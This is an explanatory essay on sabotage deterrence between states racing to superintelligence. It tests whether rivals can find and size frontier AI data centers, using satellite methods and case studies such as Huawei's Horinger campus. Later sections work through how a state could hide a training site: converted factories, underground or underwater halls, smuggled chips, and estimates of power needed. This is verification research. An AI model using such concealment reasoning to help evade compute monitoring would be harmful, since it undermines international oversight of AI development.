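# Data-center visibility as the premise of AI sabotage deterrence

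## What sabotage deterrence proposes and what it assumes about data centers

Sabotage deterrence is the idea that rival states can keep one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI training.

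The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either superpower could expect to be destroyed if it attacked. A nuclear power can make that threat without knowing much about its enemy's laboratories, but a state that threatens to sabotage an AI project has to find the project's data centers, work out what they are doing, and be able to disable them. Whether it can do so depends on the physical form AI development takes.

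### Why frontier training has needed large data centers

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model's outputs improve. Each round of adjustment takes a vast amount of arithmetic, which specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do in parallel. For at least a decade, developers have had a fairly dependable way to improve models, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe as turning ever larger amounts of data and computing power into steadily better performance. A developer who wants the most capable model therefore needs a great many chips.

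The chips have also needed to sit close together. When thousands of them share a training run, each works on a piece of the problem, and they must exchange results before the next round can start. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. Developers have therefore packed the chips into large halls and linked them with very fast wiring, and the halls have grown into campuses that draw as much electricity as a city. A campus needs its own substations to supply that electricity, and it needs heavy cooling equipment because almost all of the electricity becomes heat.

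A frontier training site is a data center, or a group of linked ones, large enough to train the most capable models of its time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power, and their case for sabotage depends on that concentration. The same buildings can also run finished models for paying customers, so an observer cannot determine a site's purpose from its size alone.

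### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM's argument begins with what a state would lose if a rival alone reached superintelligence. Hendrycks returned to this point six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics written with Adam Khoja. They mention possible new weapons, such as missile defenses that could neutralize a rival's nuclear arsenal, but put more weight on speed. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and field one breakthrough after another faster than anyone could respond. Promises would not help, and in their example Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful use.

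They consider the most plausible route to such a lead to be an intelligence recursion, in which many AIs design their successors without human involvement. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, too little for either to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one, because the leader's research would then run at machine speed. Rendall and colleagues, however, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. This doubt does not completely undermine MAIM, because a government may act on a fear that later proves exaggerated.

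A rival also has reason to worry that the leading state may lose control of what it builds. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says that a state that builds superintelligence makes its rivals insecure if it keeps control of it, and every state insecure if it loses control. Because the rival is threatened either way, it can decide to interfere without working out which outcome is more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a loss of control would also alarm the developer's own allies.

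Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning to argue against a policy that has support in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump presenting AI as a contest that someone must win, though they judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that a crash program assumes that rivals will not respond. It argues that other states would see the program coming and would have both the motive and the means to stop it.

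The means form an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues use "maiming attack" for any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to a missile strike. Espionage comes before any such attack. It damages nothing, and a state uses it to learn what it could disrupt. Covert sabotage follows, then cyberattacks that the victim can plainly recognize as attacks, then physical strikes on data centers. At the top, a state widens the conflict to assets unrelated to AI.

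In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives two reasons for escalating gradually. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down, and an attacker unsure whether a mild measure will work can try it before using a harsher one.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM is already the default, without any treaty, because states have the motive and the means to sabotage rival AI projects. States that seek an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", and that expectation should discourage them from trying. In the paper's questions and answers, they deny that this is a call to attack.

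Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as "unstructured preemption", which their proposals would turn into something steadier. On that wording, the default today is only an incentive to sabotage, and states have yet to build stable deterrence. Even that incentive was hard to observe in the spring of 2025, when MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, states were not yet visibly threatening or sabotaging one another's AI progress. Espionage and preparation may leave few public traces, or governments may not yet have believed the stakes were as high as the argument requires.

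### An earlier proposal to use force against data centers

Two years before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at MIRI, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs in *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, an op-ed that TIME published on March 29, 2023. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exception for militaries. They would lower the ceiling as algorithms grew more efficient. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Many readers now associate this proposal with MAIM.

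Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it, so he proposed using force even against countries that had not signed the agreement. In an addendum of March 31, 2023, he conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that such a strike would be extraordinary, and he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He also corrected the common misreading that he had proposed using nuclear weapons against data centers. He had proposed that the alliance accept some risk that a nuclear-armed target would retaliate.

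Both proposals put data centers under threat, but they differ on who would act. In the TIME op-ed, a coalition enforces a rule that its members also obey, and Yudkowsky calls this lawful force, comparable to the police power behind any law. Under MAIM, each state judges for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable and acts alone to protect its position. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the treaty version, in which monitoring comes first and signatories use military force only against a state determined to press ahead.

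The two schemes also require different kinds of knowledge. A moratorium forbids large clusters themselves, so an enforcer only has to find an unauthorized one. MAIM leaves large data centers legal and forbids only certain uses of them, so a state has to learn what a rival's ordinary facility is computing. MIRI criticizes MAIM for this reason and recommends drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, although this would mean giving up or delaying some of the benefits of advanced AI.

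### Denial, punishment and prevention

Deterrence discourages an act by changing what people expect to happen if they attempt it. Theorists distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the act look likely to fail, as when a heavy lock persuades a thief that he won't be able to steal a bicycle. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens a penalty, as when the prospect of a fine keeps a driver from parking in front of a fire station. Prevention removes the ability to act, whatever the person expects, as when a host takes a drunken guest's car keys.

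Nuclear deterrence between great powers rests mainly on punishment. Neither side can reliably stop the other's missiles, so each keeps a secure second strike, meaning forces that would survive a first attack and could still retaliate. The threatened blow comes afterwards. In MAIM the blow comes beforehand and falls on the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja draw this contrast themselves: MAD is retaliation, MAIM is preemption, and the closer parallel is American action against Iran's nuclear program. (Strategists often keep "preemption" for striking an enemy who is about to attack and use "prevention" for stopping a future capability. MAIM mostly involves the latter, and the original paper speaks of preventive sabotage.)

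A developer that expects its project to be stopped faces deterrence by denial, because the project looks likely to fail. MAIM therefore avoids some requirements of nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it doesn't need assured retaliation, and that it doesn't depend on anyone tracing an attack to its source, since the training run is ruined whoever sabotaged it.

Preventive sabotage is harder to time than retaliation, which can wait until an attack has removed all doubt. A state has to sabotage a rival's AI project based on a forecast, while the project is still unfinished and perhaps harmless, and if it waits for certainty it may be too late. The argument for MAIM therefore depends heavily on what one state can see of another's data centers.

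At the top of the escalation ladder, states return to deterrence by punishment, because threatening assets unrelated to AI means threatening harm beyond the failure of the project. MIRI suspects that MAIM would end up there, since sabotage may only delay a project, and a delay is a weak deterrent against a state that believes world dominance is within reach. The shift would matter because punishment tends to be less stable and more escalatory than credible denial.

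### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains a forecast about how states will behave and a recommendation about what they should preserve, and critics have often responded to one when they meant to respond to the other. Delaney's review of this literature, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, calls the forecast descriptive MAIM and the recommendation normative MAIM. The descriptive claim is that no leading state will develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone, because of sabotage or the threat of it. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under that continuing threat, and that people should try to bring this about.

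Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity, and attaches a rough personal probability to each:

- China expects a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless: about 70%.
- Given that expectation, China takes action that sets American AI development back by at least six months: about 60%.
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.

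Each figure is conditional on the steps before it, so the probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.25. The figures are one analyst's judgments and aren't based on data, but they show how a forecast can seem persuasive at every step and still be less likely than not. The result also depends on the threshold Delaney chooses. Low-level sabotage could become routine without stopping AI development, and MIRI reports that this often happens in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players acting for the United States and China covertly sabotage each other, and both programs continue more slowly. Abecassis calls this a limited sample.

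A reader can accept the forecast without accepting the recommendation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, describes a "Threat of Sabotage" world as one possible future, in which countries slow AI development through sabotage and deterrence. It lists that world among those with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe and recommends an international halt instead. According to Delaney, the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to align AI with human intentions without extra time, and how much one minds a future that the United States and China share.

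These preferences lead to opposite advice about data centers. Delaney observes that someone who wants MAIM to work should favor remote sites that a rival could disable with little loss of life, and should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals keep some view of the project. Someone who would rather see the United States win the race should harden its data centers and invest in spreading training across many of them. Hendrycks and Khoja firmly take the first position. They write that a MAIM framework keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other", and they recommend against hardening that a rival could read as a drastic escalation.

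### Five premises

The phrase "visible and vulnerable" packs several claims together, and any of them could fail while the others hold. Spelled out, sabotage deterrence assumes that:

1. A rival can find the sites that matter.
2. It can tell a dangerous project from ordinary use, in time.
3. It can disable enough computing to stop the project.
4. The developer believes all this and holds back.
5. The mutual exposure does not itself provoke a strike.

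MIRI tests MAIM against a checklist from general deterrence theory that overlaps with the five premises. The checklist requires a red line, an action that a state says or implies will trigger its response, and the other side must be unable to reach its goal without crossing that line. The deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly, and it needs credible capability and will. The harm it threatens must exceed the expected gain, and the other side must be responsive to the prospect of harm at all. The five premises tie these conditions to the physical facts about data centers, and the last also addresses whether a working threat is safe to live with, which the checklist omits.

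Premise 1 concerns location visibility, a rival's ability to find a site and estimate its size. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as nearly self-evident. They write that a superintelligence compound in the desert would be "easily observed by satellite", and in a later passage on computing power that undeclared data centers are "easily detected via satellite imagery." An essay in Persuasion also argues that the size of the industrial process makes monitoring and intervention possible, but warns that better algorithms and more efficient chips could end this within a few years. The premise requires more than the desert example suggests, because a rival needs confidence that no comparable site is missing from its list, and a state planning a breakout has the strongest reason to hide one.

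Premise 2 concerns activity visibility, the ability to tell what a located site is computing and how far the work has progressed. To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose, among other measures, distinguishing destabilizing projects from acceptable use, so that states do not attack facilities that merely serve customers. Their example of a red line is the intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks describes in a post quoted by MIRI as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, probably for months, in a way that outsiders could discern and disrupt. Much depends on whether rivals can detect a recursion in time to stop it. Abecassis thinks one might finish in days or weeks, before a rival could react, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles." Satellite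 images can show buildings but not research progress, which is one reason MAIM's proponents want inspections to supplement espionage.

Premise 3 concerns whether rivals can do enough damage to the projects they see. The ladder of maiming attacks assumes that sabotage is relatively easy. Hendrycks and Khoja give three reasons to think it is: most laboratories have lax security, the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and the data centers are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Critics question whether the damage would be enough, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the possibility that it would not be for the project that worries adversaries most. If a rival can only slow a project down, whether the delay is enough depends on what the rival does with the time.

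Premise 4 is about the developer's beliefs. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state seeking a monopoly must assume its project will be maimed. The state has to hold this belief before the race begins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that MAIM works only if key stakeholders already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who has not heard of it.

Even a state that believes the threat of sabotage may not be deterred. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, argue that a state that halts its program loses much the same thing as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well try. This is a weakness of pure denial, which deters only if a failed attempt leaves a state worse off than not trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the attempt would be costly, since the developer would have to spend heavily on protection at the expense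 of research. They also argue that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could steer a state determined to race toward safer ones, and that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. This last point is sensible, but it is a weaker claim than the statement that rivals will maim a project before it nears completion.

Premise 5 concerns crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on it when they compare maintaining MAIM with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to remain exposed to each other's missiles, and when they recommend building data centers away from cities so that an attack on one would be less likely to widen into war. Rehman and colleagues fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this danger exists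 but attribute it to the AI race itself. They argue that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models, and that MAIM would make this less likely by giving such a state milder options.

The answer depends partly on whether the other premises hold. A state might be able to find and destroy its rival's data centers but not know what they are computing. It would then lack the information that would let it wait, so every large new site would give it a reason to consider striking while a strike would still work.

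## Finding a frontier data center, and hiding one

Premise 1 holds only if a state can find all of its rival's frontier training sites. The best public evidence on whether it can comes from Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an open database of large AI data centers, compiled from commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. Governments also have spy satellites and informants, so Epoch AI's findings are roughly the minimum a determined rival could learn.

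### What gives a large site away

Construction is usually the first physical sign. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the analysts use Sentinel-2 satellite images, which are coarse but free and frequent, to date when land was cleared and roofs appeared. In one case, they knew only that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a wide stretch of freshly cleared ground, and recognized the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. The analysts also find some sites by accident, as when they noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites near a Meta site they were studying in a business park.

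From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the analysts look for a combination of equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside, around the building or on its roof, where their fans are visible. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in a row along the building. Almost every site also has a substation, because even sites that start with their own power plant tend to join the grid later. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables still come out of it. Thermal images from drones sometimes help the analysts tell when a site has started running.

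Public records also contain details of American sites. A developer normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel backup generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity is a fair guide to peak power because developers have often sized backup to carry the whole site at full load, although Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest sites. An application may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Some companies disclose more than permits require. Crusoe, which develops data centers, published the power capacity and number of GPUs at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Elon Musk has posted several times about the two Colossus data centers.

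Purchases can indicate that a large cluster exists before anyone knows where it is. A frontier site takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and very few companies make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds that data centers contain many other specialized components, whose suppliers' records could also help reveal a hidden site.

### From a satellite image to a computing estimate

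Once the analysts have found a site, they estimate its size mainly from its cooling equipment, because the capacity to remove heat indicates how much electricity the owner expects to use. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The analysts count the units in the image and calculate:

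IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from sources such as lighting and power supplies. The analysts multiply IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others to get the whole facility's peak demand. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling-water flow listed in a permit for the building works out to almost exactly the same capacity.

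Epoch AI then infers the likely type of chip from its data on which companies own which chips, assuming that about three months pass between sale and installation. To estimate the number of chips, it divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the power for servers and the network. To compare chips of different makes, it converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of 8-bit operations per second.

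Every step of the estimate can introduce errors. A cooling unit's real capacity can be double or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it, but they had used those same figures to tune the model, which makes the agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. More cautiously, they estimate that 80% of power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. The analysts' first calculation for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin came to 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an impossible figure for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

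They caught that error because the answer was absurd, and they catch others by comparing sources. For the Abilene site, they had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some of their work is still hard for outsiders to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI has published its method without detailing how to analyze the images.

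### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

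The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers need more cooling because they tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. That left four complete buildings with dense cooling, which could support 286 MW of IT power. Three of them showed signs of operating. One image appears to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fan blades appear in a different place in each color because they were turning and the satellite records the colors a moment apart.

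A building with enough cooling for 286 MW may still have empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, therefore scales each building's capacity by the reported occupancy rate for the Horinger development zone, about 76%, which gives 170 MW for the three buildings in use. Epoch AI then matched each building's opening date with Huawei's chip sales four months earlier, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the estimate for the site is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

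Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW. The estimate for Horinger has a wide range, but even at the top of it, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power, unless the figure for Colossus 2 is also badly wrong. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028, when another building with room for 100,000 newer Ascend chips should bring it to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

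Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity but uses about 18% as much power. Huawei's chips need roughly two and a half times as much electricity as SpaceX's for the same work, and every extra megawatt requires more cooling and a larger power supply. As long as export controls keep China on less efficient chips, a Chinese site will be easier to spot than an American one with the same capability.

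The most encouraging result for premise 1 is how closely outsiders could follow the project. They dated the clearing of the land to October 8, 2023, and the opening of the first building to June 2025, and they watched cooling towers go up on another building after its shell was complete. But satellite images provided only part of the information. An official ceremony marked the start of construction. Huawei's documentation showed that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, and a local government notice in September 2026 announced the completion of a fourth building. The occupancy rate and the performance of the chips also came from public disclosures. Nobody was hiding Horinger, and if the Chinese government had wanted to, it could have started by withholding those documents.

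Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-center hubs and examined several leading candidates closely. They concluded that only two, VNET's site at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search is good evidence about places where data centers are expected, but a government planning a secret project has good reason to build it somewhere else.

### How much computing is at known sites

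According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3 the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That interval implies that between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing capacity is at sites Epoch AI has not catalogued.

Most of the computing missing from the database is probably not hidden. The database leaves out nearly all data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the biggest. Epoch AI thinks the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Still, the figures only partly support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. By the central estimate, 86 of the largest sites hold a little less than half of it.

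Epoch AI gives only a worldwide coverage figure. Since most of the sites are American, its coverage of China is likely to be thinner. The Horinger study hints at how much thinner. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, but Horinger, one of China's largest data centers, held only about 11% of them in August. The other 800,000 or so were elsewhere, though some must have been at Wuhu and other known sites.

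The owners of frontier AI chips are easier to trace than the chips' locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports, using Epoch AI's data, that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belong to owners in China, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. A rival who knows that a company owns half a million chips can start by looking for that company's data centers, but the chips may be spread over a dozen sites.

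No single site dominates. If the average chip in that count performed like an H100, Colossus 2 would hold about a twentieth of the world's total. Sabotage deterrence depends less on the total than on the few sites that could train the most capable model, and these are becoming easier to spot as they grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the power capacity of the largest has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This growth also makes any list of the leading sites out of date within a year.

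### How a state might hide a site

Size is the main obstacle to concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify an undisguised data center above about 10 MW, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. It could fit on about 2,000 square meters, but it would need the kind of cooling towers that normally serve far larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site of about 1 MW would use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100s would fit in a shipping container.

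Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW threshold comes largely from one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, and deliberate concealment would make the task harder. A frontier training site is ten to a hundred times the threshold, so a state that wants to hide one has to disguise something that would ordinarily be obvious.

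An ordinary industrial building may be the easiest place to hide a data center. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, argue that deliveries, staff movements and construction there would attract little attention. Heavy electricity use would not necessarily expose the data center either, because some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power at a steady rate day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW, and individual sites can reach 500 MW. Such a factory or mine already has a grid connection and a history of heavy consumption, so converting it into a data center would show mainly in the cooling.

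Even the cooling equipment is sometimes hard to see. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

A state could also build underground, in a mine or a hall dug for the purpose. Teague and colleagues suggest that it could pass off the construction as mining or civil engineering and generate its own power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), caution that techniques for detecting underground construction may be unable to tell a data center from other excavations. Burial hides the building and offers some protection against attack, but it does not hide the heat, which must still be released somewhere.

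Some people have worried about underwater data centers because the sea would absorb their heat. Once running, such a site might be practically undetectable. Teague and colleagues calculate that at a depth of about 35 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second would disperse 200 MW of heat and keep surface warming below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Listening devices would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect it, usually inside the host state's territorial waters.

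A data center on the seabed would be hard to keep running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many common faults require a technician to unplug, clean or replace a part, which is very difficult underwater. Construction would also draw attention, since only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps half or fewer of those can handle the heavy power cables that a large site needs. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could hide a data center much more easily on land.

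### Smuggled and undeclared chips

A secret site needs chips that the rival cannot trace to it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gives Chinese buyers a reason to hide their purchases whether or not they also want to hide a data center. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Emily Tavenner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner equates their combined computing power to that of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

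A larger quantity reached China through deceptive paperwork. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. RAND estimates that these dies gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s.

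Neither figure measures hidden data centers. A chip smuggled past American customs officers may end up in a building that is visible to satellites. Smuggling does make it harder to locate data centers from chip sales, because the seller's records end at a front company. Investigators can sometimes trace the chips further. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

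### A worked example

A Chinese developer that wanted a secret site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, the size that Teague and colleagues use for a frontier training run, would need about 132,000 Ascend 910Cs, since each has 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. At Horinger, about 113,000 Ascend chips share 170 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts each including servers and networking. At that rate, the secret site's IT equipment would draw about 200 MW, and Epoch AI's multipliers of 1.2 and 1.4 put the whole facility's demand at 240 to 280 MW.

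If the developer had Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, each about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, it would need 40,000 of them. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to performance, they would draw about 85 MW. The table shows both cases and what it would take to match Colossus 2.

| Size of the hidden site | With Ascend 910C chips | With Nvidia B200 or B300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 132,000 chips, about 200 MW | 40,000 chips, about 85 MW |
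| 1.1 million H100-equivalents (Colossus 2) | 1.5 million chips, about 2,200 MW | 445,000 chips, about 950 MW |

The smaller site looks feasible. If floor area grows in proportion to the number of chips, the site would need about 20,000 square meters, no bigger than a large warehouse. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with a nuclear navy might be able to power the site without drawing on the grid. If built with Nvidia chips, the site would need less than a tenth of the number that smugglers are thought to have brought into China in two years.

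Several signs would remain. With Ascend chips, the site would have to shed as much heat as seven to nine of the cooling towers at Google's Omaha building can remove. The 132,000 chips would be about 15% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, which would leave a large gap in the accounts of anyone tracking sales. If faults were as frequent per chip as at Meta, the site would have about 60 interruptions a day and would need technicians around the clock, any of whom might talk.

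Whether such a site could train a frontier model depends on the date. Epoch AI's trend implies that the largest site in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents about two years ago. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it estimated that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The hidden site would have a twenty-fifth of that capacity and would need more than six years to match three months of computing at the larger scale.

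Matching Colossus 2 in secret would be much harder. With 910Cs, it would take more chips than Huawei had sold by March 2026 and more than twice the power of Colossus 2. With Nvidia chips, it would take about as many as the estimated total smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and they would all have to be of the newest generation and go to one buyer. So a state could plausibly hide a site that would have led the world two years ago, but it is unlikely to be able to hide one that matches today's leader.

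### How much a state could hide, and for how long

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They think that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They also use production figures to estimate a rough upper limit. After analysts trace as many chips as they can to an owner, on the order of a million may remain unaccounted for, and no hidden cluster of untraced chips can be larger than that. This limit is too high to be reassuring, since a million good chips would be enough for another Colossus 2. It also holds only if the known owners aren't hiding anything themselves.

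The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about a world with an agreement. Its *AI 2040* sets out a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that under such a deal the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because giant data centers are hard to hide and they could trace the rest through customer records. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, so the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000, enough for several sites like the one in the example. The estimate assumes that the two governments share records and let inspectors in. A state practicing sabotage deterrence would have neither advantage and should expect to miss more.

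How long a site could stay hidden is harder to estimate than these quantities. A site built from scratch is exposed to detection long before it can be used. At Horinger, the first building opened 20 months after the land was cleared, and Epoch AI estimates that it takes about two years to go from starting a building's shell to full operation. The developer would then have to keep the site secret through months of training. Moving into an existing building could avoid much of the exposure during construction.

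A hidden site also falls further behind the largest site unless it expands. If it starts with a tenth of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, and the largest continues to double every seven months, it will have only a fortieth as much after 14 months. To keep up, it would need regular deliveries of new chips and cooling equipment, and each delivery could expose it.

Progress in software and hardware, however, makes dangerous sites easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for any given capability, and better hardware fits more computing into a smaller building. A site may therefore become able to train a dangerous system even as it falls further behind the leader. The sites that matter are easiest to find while superintelligence can be trained only at the very largest ones, and harder to find if a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents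 is enough.

### Unfound sites and unrecognized ones

A rival can also find a frontier data center but fail to recognize it as one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it misses many Chinese ones. An intelligence agency could plausibly locate all of them and still not know which dozen to worry about.

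At Horinger, the buildings in the northern zone look almost the same as those in the other two zones, but Epoch AI dismissed them because their roofs had no cooling towers. If Huawei added the towers, these buildings would become important within months, and the analysts would notice only if they kept looking. Even in the United States, Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell which company is using a data center, or how much of it, because AI developers rent computing power under secret contracts. Working out what a known site is computing is even harder.

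A state that has overlooked a site entirely may believe its threat of sabotage is intact when it is worthless, and may not find out until the rival's project has succeeded. If it has found the site but misjudged it, a single defector or leaked contract can correct the error, because the state already knows the location and construction history.

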